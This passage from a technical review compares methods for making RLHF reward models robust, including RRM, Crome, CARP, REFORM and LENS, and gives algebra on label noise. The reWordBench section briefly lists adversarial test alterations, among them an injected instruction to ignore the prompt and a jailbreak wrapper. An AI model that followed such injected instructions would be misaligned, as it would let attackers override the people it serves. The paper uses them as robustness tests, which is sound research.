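Here x runs over the new answer and the similar examples, and sim(x) is x's similarity to the new answer, which is 1 for the new answer itself.

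Suppose the reward model gives a new answer a score of 2.0, and the search finds two training examples. One has a similarity of 0.97 and a score of 1.0, and the other has a similarity of 0.96 and a score of 0.5. The fused score is

(1 × 2.0 + 0.97 × 1.0 + 0.96 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.97 + 0.96) = 3.45 / 2.93 ≈ 1.18

Every example has to pass the 0.95 threshold, so the weights are almost equal. A plain average of the three scores would be 1.17. The new answer's own score gets about a third of the weight, and less as the search finds more examples. If the search finds none, the score stays at 2.0.

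Unlike weight averaging, RewardFusion does not merge models. It also does not use the human labels on the examples it finds. It can therefore smooth out an odd score for a particular wording, but it cannot correct a mistake that the reward model also makes on all the similar examples.

RewardFusion's threshold has a large effect. In a test by Shen and colleagues whose baseline scores match those for WMT, response consistency was 56.4% with a threshold of 1.0, which turns the method off. It rose to 58.4% at 0.95, then fell to 57.6% at 0.9 and 52.2% at 0.75. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 78.0% to 73.0%, at the lowest threshold. A looser search probably brings in examples that resemble the new one but deserve a different score, which is the confusion that contrast pairs test for. They chose 0.95 on separate development data, but another dataset or embedding program might need a different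 value.

How often the search finds anything at 0.95 is unknown. It might find something for most answers in a dataset with many near-identical texts, but for hardly any in varied chatbot conversations.

### The size of the gains

The table gives averages over the four datasets. Both versions of the work report the same consistency scores but some different figures for ordinary accuracy.

| Method | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary accuracy, 2023 | Ordinary accuracy, ICLR |
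|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Task mixing | 53.0% | 48.8% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| ConvexDA | 56.5% | 53.7% | 75.8% | 76.1% |
| RewardFusion | 55.6% | 53.2% | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| ConvexDA and RewardFusion | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% | 76.2% |
| Direct training on contrast pairs | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| People without search tools | 82.8% | 81.7% | – | – |

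Together, ConvexDA and RewardFusion raised response consistency by 3.7 points, about an eighth of the gap to unaided people, and instruction consistency by 4.7 points, about a seventh of the gap. The resulting reward model still gets more than 40% of the comparisons wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

Much of the benefit of ConvexDA and RewardFusion overlaps, although Shen and colleagues call the two methods complementary. ConvexDA alone raised instruction consistency by 4.3 points and RewardFusion alone by 3.8. Together they raised it by 4.7, only 0.4 points more than ConvexDA alone. On Twitter, the combination scored lower on instruction consistency than RewardFusion alone.

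There are no error bars on any of these results, and no report of how many contrast pairs each dataset contains. The size matters a great deal here. With 1,000 pairs per dataset, the standard error of a four-dataset average would be about 0.8 points, and a gain of 3.7 would be hard to put down to chance. With 100 pairs per dataset it would be about 2.5 points, and the same gain would be much less convincing. (Testing both models on the same pairs usually makes the difference between them somewhat more precise than this.)

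Besides sampling error, results vary between training runs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that repeated runs with the same configuration disagreed on the ranking of 15% to 19% of pairs. Only repeated runs could show how much of a three-point gain comes from the method. The StackExchange comparison has another problem because its standard reward model came from a different project and may differ from the others in more than the defence.

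The best evidence that the effect is real is that it appeared in every comparison. In the ICLR version, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three smaller models, of 1.5 to 6 billion parameters. Across the four models, four datasets and two consistency scores, the combined method beat standard training in all 32 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same contrast pairs, but chance alone would rarely produce this result. The gains for the smaller models were only 1.4 to 2.2 points.

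Scores from the combined method also agreed better with graded human ratings. This was tested on Twitter and RealSumm, where people had rated several answers to each prompt. The rank correlation between scores and ratings rose from 0.456 to 0.597 on one dataset and from 0.361 to 0.423 on the other. These gains are larger than expected from the contrast scores. If the correlations pool answers to different prompts, part of the gain could come from making scores more comparable across prompts rather than from ranking answers to the same prompt better.

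The gains in ordinary accuracy are too small to interpret. In the 2023 version, the combined method gained 0.3 points, which is no more than the difference between the standard models here and the standard model in the poisoning experiment, which scored 75.3% on clean text.

### Errors in the published figures

The ICLR version raises the combined method's gain in ordinary accuracy from 0.3 to 0.6 points without explaining the change. Its figures for the four datasets average 76.0%, not the reported 76.2%, so the gain would be 0.4 points.

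The figure for ConvexDA's response consistency is also in doubt. The main results give 56.5%, but two appendix tables in the ICLR version give 55.6%. In those tables, ConvexDA's scores for all four datasets are identical to RewardFusion's, which suggests that someone copied the wrong row. The comparison with ordinary augmentation supports the higher figure, since its 59.9% for WMT matches the main results. One of the two tables also says the ConvexDA scores used rewordings by T5, a language model, although the method's description mentions only synonym databases. Two other paraphrasing programs gave almost the same scores, so the choice of program probably matters little.

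Among the smaller models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same instruction consistency on StackExchange under standard training, ConvexDA, RewardFusion and the combination. Two different models would be unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point in all four cases, which weakens the evidence from the 32 comparisons a little.

Finally, the 2023 version lists a gain of 11.2 points in response consistency for direct training on contrast pairs, but the scores in the same table, 64.2% and 53.6%, differ by 10.6. The task-mixing model scored 53.0%, which would give a gain of 11.2, so the team may have subtracted the wrong baseline. None of these errors reverses a conclusion, but several are as large as the differences between ConvexDA and RewardFusion, so the results provide little basis for ranking one above the other.

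### Direct training on contrast pairs

Shen and colleagues got the largest gain by building contrast pairs, the format used in the test, from the training portion of each dataset and adding them to the training data. Response consistency rose to 64.2% and instruction consistency to 62.9%. Ordinary accuracy rose by one point, more than with any other method.

The team calls this comparison unfair because the reward model was trained on the test's format. They had designed ConvexDA and RewardFusion without reference to that format, to avoid training for the test. That is a reasonable objection to using 64.2% as evidence of general robustness. But a developer who wants a reward model to detect when an answer belongs to another prompt has good reason to include such cases in training. The pairs also need no manual labelling, because they are built automatically.

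Even this directly trained reward model was 18.6 points behind unaided people on response consistency, and 32.1 points behind people with search tools. A lack of suitable examples therefore explains only part of the problem, unless many more examples would have helped. The main text describes using this model, rather than the one with ConvexDA and RewardFusion, to test whether better consistency leads to better policies.

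### Whether newer reward models read the prompt

The near-chance results come from reward models built on 2023 language models and trained on narrow tasks. Newer reward models do better on a related test. Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 tasks in *RMGAP*. Each task has four answers in different styles, and each answer is paired with a prompt for which it is the best of the four. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community workshop.

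As with response consistency, which of several good answers is right depends on the prompt. The best model on pairs ranked 69.97% of them correctly. It picked the right answer out of four 49.16% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, and the top score on that measure was 49.27%. These figures are not directly comparable with 53.6%, because the prompts in this test state the desired style and language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. They suggest that current reward models take the prompt into account, though far from reliably. The best model on pairs also gave the same ranking for three phrasings of a prompt only 58% of the time, so it was still sensitive to changes in wording that should not matter.

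Results in mathematics are more mixed. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that removing the question barely affected how well reward models chose among solutions in best-of-N, while shuffling the questions hurt performance the most. The models could apparently detect when a question and solution did not match, but hardly needed the question to judge a solution's quality. This may be because a worked solution often restates enough of the problem for a reader to follow it.

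Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." For each original prompt, they averaged the scorers' scores and people's ratings of its answers. The correlation between these averages was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction, so the scores had depended heavily on the prompt.

Their work also suggests a remedy for the arbitrary constant that standard training leaves in the scores. A loss that compares scores with people's absolute ratings penalises a reward model for scoring all the answers to one prompt too high or too low. In one experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they used reward models to select the top 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. The model trained on ratings chose answers that people had rated 0.18 points higher, on a scale from 0 to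 4, than those the model with standard training chose. Such a loss should also improve instruction consistency, but it requires ratings of individual answers, which many preference datasets lack.

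## Experiments that change the training text or the mix of tasks

Training directly on contrast pairs gave the largest gain in the 2023 experiments, although the team that tried it considered the comparison unfair. Later researchers have made training on similar examples their main method. Most of them measure the result on RewardBench, which has four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (conversations where the answers differ subtly), Safety (refusing when appropriate) and Reasoning (mathematics and code).

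### RRM: borrowing answers from other prompts

If the longer answer wins 80% of the comparisons in a dataset, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by picking the longer answer. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two answers determine a signal S, which is how much better one answer meets the needs of the prompt. The answers alone determine an artifact A, such as a difference in length, bold type or stock phrases. S influences the preference label, and a good reward model should behave as if A had no direct influence on it.

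Standard training cannot always determine whether length itself affects which answer wins. Suppose the first answer wins with probability σ(b·S + c·A), where S is the difference in quality between the two answers and A is the difference in length. If the better answer is always longer by a matching amount, then A = S and only the sum b + c affects the prediction. A model with b = 1 and c = 0, which uses only quality, then fits the data exactly as well as one with b = 0 and c = 1, which uses only length.

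RRM separates the two by borrowing answers from other prompts. A program shuffles the dataset twice, which gives every example two random partners. The three examples have six answers between them, so there are 15 ways to pick two answers for the original prompt. One of these is the original pair and the other 14 are new. Three rules determine the label:

- If both answers were written for the prompt, the recorded winner wins.
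- If only one was written for the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither was, the label is a tie.

For example, suppose one prompt asks how long to hard-boil an egg, and its partner asks for the capital of Australia. Annotators preferred "Ten minutes" to "Two minutes", and "**Canberra**", in bold type, to "Sydney". For the egg prompt, the rules give labels such as these:

| First answer | Second answer | Label |
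|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Two minutes | First wins (recorded) |
| Two minutes | **Canberra** | First wins (on topic) |
| **Canberra** | Sydney | Tie |

The second and third rows are evidence against the idea that bold type makes an answer good. In the second, a wrong answer in plain type beats an answer in bold type. In the third, a winner in bold type only ties with a loser in plain type.

Many of the new pairs are too easy for a model to learn anything from, so Liu and colleagues filtered them. They trained a standard model on 700,000 pairs, ran it on a random half of the new ones, and kept a new pair only if the predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target, which is 0.5 for a tie. About 1.7 million of the 4.9 million pairs passed. They then trained RRM on the original pairs and the ones they kept, using the same recipe and base model, Gemma-2-9b-it. Both models take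 the two answers as input and predict which is better instead of scoring each answer separately, which makes ties easy to express.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%:

| Category | Standard training | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Chat Hard accounts for almost all of the net gain, because the improvement in Safety roughly cancels the losses in Chat and Reasoning. The standard model scored close to chance on Chat Hard, so it had a lot of room to improve. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which might explain why the Reasoning score did not improve, but not why it fell by four points.

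RRM also trained on more than three times as many pairs, so part of the gain could come from the extra training. A test with a planted artifact gives more direct evidence that the method works as intended. Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data, then trained a standard model and an RRM. They then added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of a policy's answers, so that it could not be a sign of quality, and had each model pick the best of 8 or 64. The standard model favoured answers with the phrase, while the phrase affected RRM's choices much less.

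### Crome: rewriting answers to be better or worse

RRM's borrowed answers are usually off-topic, so they cannot train a reward model to detect a small factual error. Crome, proposed in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs of answers that differ in a specific aspect of quality. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites answers to change one attribute at a time. It improves weak answers and degrades strong ones. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the reward model should score the better of the two higher.

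Rewriting an answer often changes more than intended. For example, making it clearer may also make it longer, which could train the reward model to prefer longer answers. Crome counters this by placing the same two answers under an unrelated prompt and labelling them a tie. Neither answer is useful there, so the longer one should not score higher. Crome does the same with original pairs and keeps only the new pairs on which a standard model is wrong or unsure.

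The loss has one term for pairs with a winner and another for ties:

loss = Σ −log σ(Δ) + λ · Σ −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

The first sum runs over the original and rewritten pairs, where Δ is the margin. The second runs over the ties, where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The experiments set the second sum's weight λ to 1. The tie term is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.127 when either answer leads by 2, so training pulls the two scores together.

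The team trained on UltraFeedback and compared Crome with standard training and with its own version of RRM. It used three base models, each in two formats: one that compares two answers side by side and one that scores each answer separately with the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Base model and format | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, side by side | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |
| Gemma-2-9B, separate scores | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |
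| Qwen2.5-7B, side by side | 78.18% | 82.04% | 83.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate scores | 72.73% | 78.20% | 80.81% |
| Gemma-2-2B, side by side | 53.75% | 66.23% | 70.69% |
| Gemma-2-2B, separate scores | 65.52% | 66.95% | 72.45% |

Crome's advertised gain of up to 5.4 points is in average RewardBench score, compared with RRM. Its average was 5.0 to 16.9 points higher than that of standard training, but the largest gain is over a standard model that scored below chance in three of the benchmark's four categories, so something had probably gone wrong in that model's training. Without that model, the gains were 5.0 to 8.1 points. Crome scored higher than RRM on Safety in all six comparisons, by 6.5 to 12.4 points, but on Chat Hard in only three of the six.

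The rewrites also bring in knowledge from a stronger model. A 9-billion-parameter reward model could learn to recognize factual errors from Gemini's examples, whatever the causal reasoning behind them. When the team repeated the experiment with a weaker, open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, as the rewriter, Crome scored 85.15%, against 82.53% for RRM and 80.61% for standard training. The method therefore does not depend on Gemini, but Gemma was still three times the size of the reward model, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of learning from a larger model.

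Other experiments varied how the ties were made. Every version with ties was more robust than a version with only upgrades and degradations. Ties that used unrelated prompts worked best on RewardBench. On altered text, the best ties paired the winning answer with the losing answer, rewritten to match the winner's content but keep its own style.

The team also proves that, under idealised conditions, the error in what the model learns depends mainly on the number of real quality attributes and only weakly on the number of irrelevant ones. But the proof assumes each rewrite changes exactly one attribute, which no language model can guarantee.

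### A prompt-matching term instead of new text

A more recent method changes the loss rather than the training text. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program, called the decoder, that is trained to reconstruct a prompt's embedding from an answer to it. If the answer addresses the prompt, the reconstruction should be close. The researchers train the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, on the theory that the content the four answers share comes from the prompt, while differences in style average out.

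The reconstruction error then enters the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ( margin + k · (e₁ − e₂) )

Here e₁ is the error for the preferred answer, e₂ is the error for the other one, and k sets the strength of the added term. At a margin of 1, the slope of the standard loss is 0.269. If the preferred answer matches the prompt better and the added term is −1, the slope rises to 0.5, and the pair has almost twice the effect on training. If the preferred answer matches worse and the term is +1, the slope falls to 0.119. CARP therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the preferred answer also matches the prompt better.

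The decoder scored the original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it scored the preferred answer above the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score adds information the labels do not contain. It also means the score cannot show which labels are wrong.

Lu and colleagues trained on 70,000 pairs drawn from the same collection that Liu and colleagues used. With Gemma-2-9B, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83% when averaged over all pairs, and from 83.09% to 85.42% when averaged over categories. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the category average rose by only 1.1 points. Safety accuracy fell at both sizes, by 1.5 and 4.2 points, because the decoder treats refusals as off topic. It fell even though Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term for the most extreme cases.

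CARP beat RRM by about one point in three of the four overall comparisons and lost the fourth by a similar amount. Lu and colleagues report CARP with its best-performing value of k, but they ran RRM with the settings recommended for the original, much larger dataset. This difference in tuning alone could produce a one-point lead.

Their results are more useful as an independent test of RRM. There are now four comparisons of RRM with standard training on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, and the table gives the change in percentage points for each:

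| Experiment | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, side by side | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
| *Causal Rubrics*, side by side | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| *Causal Rubrics*, separate scores | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 | +4.3 |
| Lu and colleagues, separate scores | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 | +1.3 |

The average and Chat Hard scores improve in every experiment. Safety and Reasoning scores improve in some experiments and decline in others, so the Safety gain and Reasoning loss that Liu and colleagues found do not appear to be stable properties of the method. The training data differ between experiments, and Lu and colleagues had to add a separate penalty for ties because the Bradley-Terry loss does not account for them.

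RRM's second rule may explain part of the problem with Safety. If a prompt asks for something harmful and the rejected answer complies, the rule still ranks that answer above a harmless answer to another question. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected answer is normally acceptable, which is reasonable for most conversations but less so for requests that a model should refuse.

### Training against paraphrases

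RRM and Crome mainly teach a reward model what to react to. *reWordBench* tests whether it can ignore changes that do not matter. The benchmark alters RewardBench in 28 ways, which fall into three groups:

- Fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation, or putting the preferred answer in front of the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.
- Changes that resemble everyday noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases, translation into Spanish and back, or conversion to speech and back to text.
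- Changes for one subject, such as shortening the variable names in a program, or wrapping a harmful request in a well-known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training).

Some of the 28 changes slightly affect an answer's quality, so the benchmark applies each change to both answers where possible and checks only whether the reward model still ranks the better one higher. Among seven leading reward models that score answers separately, the model that was most accurate on the original text lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

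The proposed defence penalises a reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. Llama-3-70B-instruct paraphrased the answers in HelpSteer2, where people rate each answer instead of choosing between two. The loss for each answer is

( R(x, y) − s )² + α · ( R(x, y) − R(x, y′) )²

where R is the reward model's score, s is the human rating, y′ is the paraphrase and α is 10. For comparison, the team also tried ordinary augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as one more training example with the same rating. The table gives accuracy on the original text and then on the altered text.

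| Category | Standard | Augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The team emphasises that the penalty roughly halved the loss of accuracy on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Accuracy on altered text rose by 3.6 points, which accounts for less than half of that improvement. The rest comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original text. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate than the standard one on both original and altered text, even though the alterations reduced its accuracy by less. A smaller drop is therefore a poor measure of a defence unless the starting accuracy is similar. HelpSteer2 contains no examples aimed at safety,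 which may be why that category suffered most.

Accuracy on altered text rose by 3 to 4 points in the other three categories, but accuracy on ordinary text fell by 1.7 to 4.2 points. This trade-off is worthwhile only if a developer expects a lot of unusual input, such as the answers a policy produces as it drifts during reinforcement learning.

The penalty also helped with changes other than paraphrasing. On Reasoning, the drop caused by all these other changes shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 points, while the drop caused by paraphrasing rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5. This suggests that the penalty makes a model less sensitive to wording in general, rather than only teaching it to recognise paraphrases.

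Crome beat the other methods on 21 of the 23 text alterations its team could reproduce, although it never trains on such changes. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8% relative to its score on the original text, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead on altered text comes from its higher original accuracy.

### Training on a reward model's own mistakes

Paraphrases are a general precaution, and many of them do not fool the model at all. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, search for answers that do. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

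1. Train a reward model in the standard way and select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss.
2. For each prompt, let a policy trained on the preferences write a new answer. At every step, take the five most likely next words or word fragments and choose among them with a formula that favours a low score from the reward model while keeping the text readable. The result should be a good answer with a bad score.
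3. Do the reverse with a policy trained on reversed preferences, to get bad answers with good scores.
4. Keep a new answer only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the other answer in the original pair.
5. Add the corrected pairs to the data and train a new reward model from scratch.

Pathmanathan and Huang call the selected 5% the most influential pairs, citing their earlier work. This seems to conflict with Wu's experiment, in which the closest calls mattered most, because the selected pairs have very low loss and therefore wide margins. The two views could both be right if wide-margin pairs shape the model early in training, but Pathmanathan and Huang don't test choosing the 5% at random or from the close calls.

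The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and two datasets, HH-RLHF and the safety dataset BeaverTails. Llama-3-70B altered the test answers by padding them with words, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases, or misspelling harmful words. On average, REFORM lost less accuracy than the standard model on the altered answers, though it did slightly worse when harmful words were capitalised.

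Accuracy on ordinary text fell only slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH-RLHF and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs, well within what chance could produce. Retraining from scratch was necessary to preserve accuracy. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the existing model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.51%.

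Some of the generated text is strange. In one published example, the new "preferred" answer is a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written with misspellings and random capitals. Training a reward model to accept such text is useful if people will submit it, for instance when the model filters content. It would be risky if a policy could learn to write that way, although the authors point out that a policy held close to a fluent starting point is unlikely to learn this.

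### New pairs without new text

Writing new answers with a large language model is slow, so Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create new embeddings directly. Their method, LENS, starts with a language model's embedding of a prompt and answer, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. It compresses this list to 16 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a small network trained to compress data and then restore it. The training also pushes preferred and rejected answers apart. LENS adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers, expands the result to 4,096 again, and treats it as a new answer with the same label. A second small network then learns to turn embeddings into scores.

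The experiments began with 1,000 preference pairs. Each trained reward model chose the best of 16 answers, and a stronger reward model scored the choice. On HH-RLHF, LENS raised this score from 1.43 without new data to 2.20 with eight times the data. A text method, which generates new text and fine-tunes a full reward model, raised it from 1.49 to 1.93. On a summarisation dataset, LENS raised the score from 0.78 to 1.48, and the text method raised it from 0.69 to 1.23. LENS took 0.4 hours, compared with 5.2 hours for the text method.

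The text method also had an advantage in this comparison, because a reward model trained on more than 100,000 pairs labelled that method's new answers, while LENS used only the original 1,000 labels.

Tao and colleagues also included a kind of control that ConvexDA lacked: they generated the same amount of data with less computation. When they added noise directly to the 4,096 numbers, the score with eight times the data was 1.46, almost the same as with no added data. When they drew new embeddings from a simple bell curve, it fell to 0.94. The compression step therefore makes a real difference. However, these gains concern a shortage of data, and the scores come from ordinary answers, so they do not measure how LENS would perform on altered text.

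### When mixing tasks helps

In 2023, pooling four tasks did not improve consistency. Two 2026 projects, both outside ordinary chatbot training, had more success with varied data.

In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for programs that turn charts, tables and SVG drawings (images stored as lists of shapes) into code. The system runs the code, and the reward model compares the resulting picture with the original, listing each difference and how serious it is. The reward model learns from annotated pairs of pictures, not from preferences. Training on all three kinds of picture together reportedly worked better than training on one kind alone.

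In all three tasks, the model looks for misplaced elements, wrong labels and missing data, and has the original picture to compare against, so practice at finding a wrong number in a table could well help it find one in a chart. In the four tasks from 2023, the model judges whether an answer fits a source text, but the errors in translations are mostly different from those in help-forum answers. All four also lacked training pairs that included an answer to a different prompt.

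*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of a gap in the data more clearly. Its reward model takes a video of a robot and the robot's instruction, and rates the robot's progress from 1 to 5. The largest public collection of such videos, Open X-Embodiment, covers 22 kinds of robot but consists mostly of successes. A reward model trained only on successes could do well in training by giving every video a 5.

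The team therefore turned successful examples into failures in two ways. The first keeps the video but changes the instruction, so a robot correctly putting a cup on a shelf becomes a failed attempt to put it in the sink. The second cuts the video short, so the task is only partly done. This produced 54,135 examples. Training without them reportedly raised the average error from 0.845 to 1.450 points on the five-point scale. The trained models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, took first and fourth place among 22 on the team's own benchmark, ahead of much larger general-purpose models.

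Changing the instruction while keeping the video applies the same idea as a contrast pair, and is similar to RRM's borrowed answers. All three stop the model from succeeding by judging the answer alone. Data from twenty-two kinds of robot did not do this by itself, because nearly all of the robots were succeeding. Mixing tasks seems to help when they share the same kinds of error or when one dataset contains examples that another lacks, but it does little when every dataset is missing the same examples. This is a guess based on three very different projects, and a proper test would keep the model fixed and vary only how much the tasks overlap.

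### What happens to a flipped label

New training data can repeat mistakes from the old data. The methods get their new labels from different sources, so they handle flipped labels differently.

| Method | Source of the new labels | Effect of a flipped original label |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Which answer is on topic | None on the new pairs |
| Crome | Whether the rewrite improved or damaged the answer | None on the upgrades, degradations and ties under unrelated prompts |
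| CARP | No new labels | The original error stays |
| Paraphrase penalty | No new labels | A wrong rating also pulls on the paraphrase's score |
| Paraphrase augmentation | The original rating | Copied once |
| REFORM | The original preferences | Copied into the new pairs |
| LENS | The original label | Copied several times |

RRM and Crome are the safest in this respect. If 10% of the 700,000 original pairs in the RRM experiment had flipped labels, the flipped pairs would make up only about 3% of the enlarged dataset. However, the borrowed answers teach a model to prefer on-topic answers, while only the original pairs teach it to choose between two on-topic answers, and 10% of those pairs would still be mislabeled.

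Randomly flipped labels should harm REFORM less than mistakes that annotators make consistently. A random flip usually produces a high loss, so few of them should end up among the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, which REFORM uses to build new examples. The reward model learns a consistent mistake, so the loss on those pairs becomes low and REFORM builds new examples on the mistake, using policies that have learned from the same labels.

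LENS has no such protection, because each new pair keeps the label of the pair it came from. Tao and colleagues prove that the new pair also keeps nearly the same true margin. If the original label is flipped, that margin is negative, so the proof implies that the new pair's label will be wrong too. With eight times the data, one mistake among the 1,000 original pairs could become about eight. ConvexDA also keeps the old label, but its new pair replaces the original, so the number of mistakes stays the same.

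These conclusions are inferred from how the methods work, since none of the results above comes from training on deliberately flipped labels. GRM was tested that way. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, which changes the training objective, not the data. A reward model normally loses the language model's ability to write, but GRM keeps it and trains the model to generate text while it learns to rank answers. Both skills rely on the same internal states, which makes it harder for the ranking loss to distort those states to fit a few odd labels. With about a quarter of the training labels flipped, GRM still led to better policies than standard training. However, it does not identify the wrong labels, and in the version that trains on preferred answers, a flipped label makes the model learn to imitate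 the worse answer.

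## What theory guarantees about training on flipped labels

Simple algebra shows how random label flips affect standard training when data are plentiful, and how to change the loss so that their effects cancel out on average. These results are exact only under assumptions that real preference data rarely meet, such as a known noise rate that is the same for every pair.

### How uniform flips shrink the margin

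Suppose that a share p of careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and that each label then has the same chance e of flipping. A label favours A either because the annotator preferred A and the label did not flip, or because the annotator preferred B and it did. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

q = (1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p) = (1 − 2e) · p + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, q is 0.74. Given unlimited data, standard training makes the predicted probability equal q, so the ideal margin is log(q / (1 − q)). Flips therefore reduce this margin from log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05.

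The order of the two answers does not change as long as e is below one half. The formula implies that q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so p and q are then on the same side of one half. This is why pairwise accuracy can stay high while the margin shrinks sharply.

| Annotators who prefer A | Ideal margin | Labels for A after 20% flips | Ideal margin after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
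| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Flipping labels shrinks the reward margin most when the preference is clear. If everyone prefers A but 20% of labels are flipped, the ideal margin cannot exceed log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* by training a reward model on one simulated pair. With standard training, the predicted probability that A is preferred settled near 1 − e, where e is the flip rate.

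The formula also implies that flipping a quarter of the labels cuts every ideal margin by at least half. In Wu's experiment, the smaller model's average margin halved before that point, but Gemma's did not. Gemma's margins were therefore not the ideal ones, perhaps because training stopped before they reached full size.

Flipped labels also cause a problem because a reward model scores each answer separately, so the margin between A and C must equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those two margins are each about 2.2, and the margin between A and C is about 4.4. After 20% of the labels are flipped, the margins that best fit each pair on its own are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, which no set of scores can produce together. If each pair has equally many labels, the best compromise puts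 neighbouring answers 0.82 apart. The scores still rank the answers correctly, but they don't match the share of labels favouring each answer in any of the three pairs.

### Limited data and uneven errors

With a finite number of labels, flips can change the order too. If a reward model is trained on five labels for very similar pairs, each with p = 0.9, the majority of labels favours the wrong answer 0.9% of the time without flips and 11.4% of the time with 20% flips. Flips multiply the signal (the distance between q and one half) by 1 − 2e, while the random variation stays about the same. To compensate, a developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2, about 6 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4.

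A large model may also memorise individual labels instead of learning the share q. We can then infer little from the algebra about how the model will rank new answers.

The argument fails for sample-dependent noise, even with unlimited data, because each pair has its own flip rate. If 60% of careful annotators prefer A, but a shared bias flips 60% of the labels on that kind of pair, only 48% of the labels favour A and the order reverses. The noise rate for the whole dataset could still be low. This is how Wu's reversal of the closest calls could do so much harm, since it flipped every label on those pairs and none elsewhere.

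Uneven noise can also distort the relative sizes of the margins, even when every flip rate is below one half. For example, a pair with p = 0.9 and 30% flips has an ideal margin of 0.66, while a pair with a weaker preference, p = 0.75, but 5% flips has a larger ideal margin of 0.97.

### A loss that cancels the flips on average

If the flip rate e is known, a developer can change the loss to undo the flips. Write ℓ(m) for the standard loss on a label that agrees with a margin of m, and ℓ(−m) for the loss on the opposite label. The aim is a corrected loss C whose average over random flips equals the clean loss, whichever answer is better:

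(1 − e) · C(m) + e · C(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1 − e) · C(−m) + e · C(m) = ℓ(−m)

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

C(m) = [ (1 − e) · ℓ(m) − e · ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

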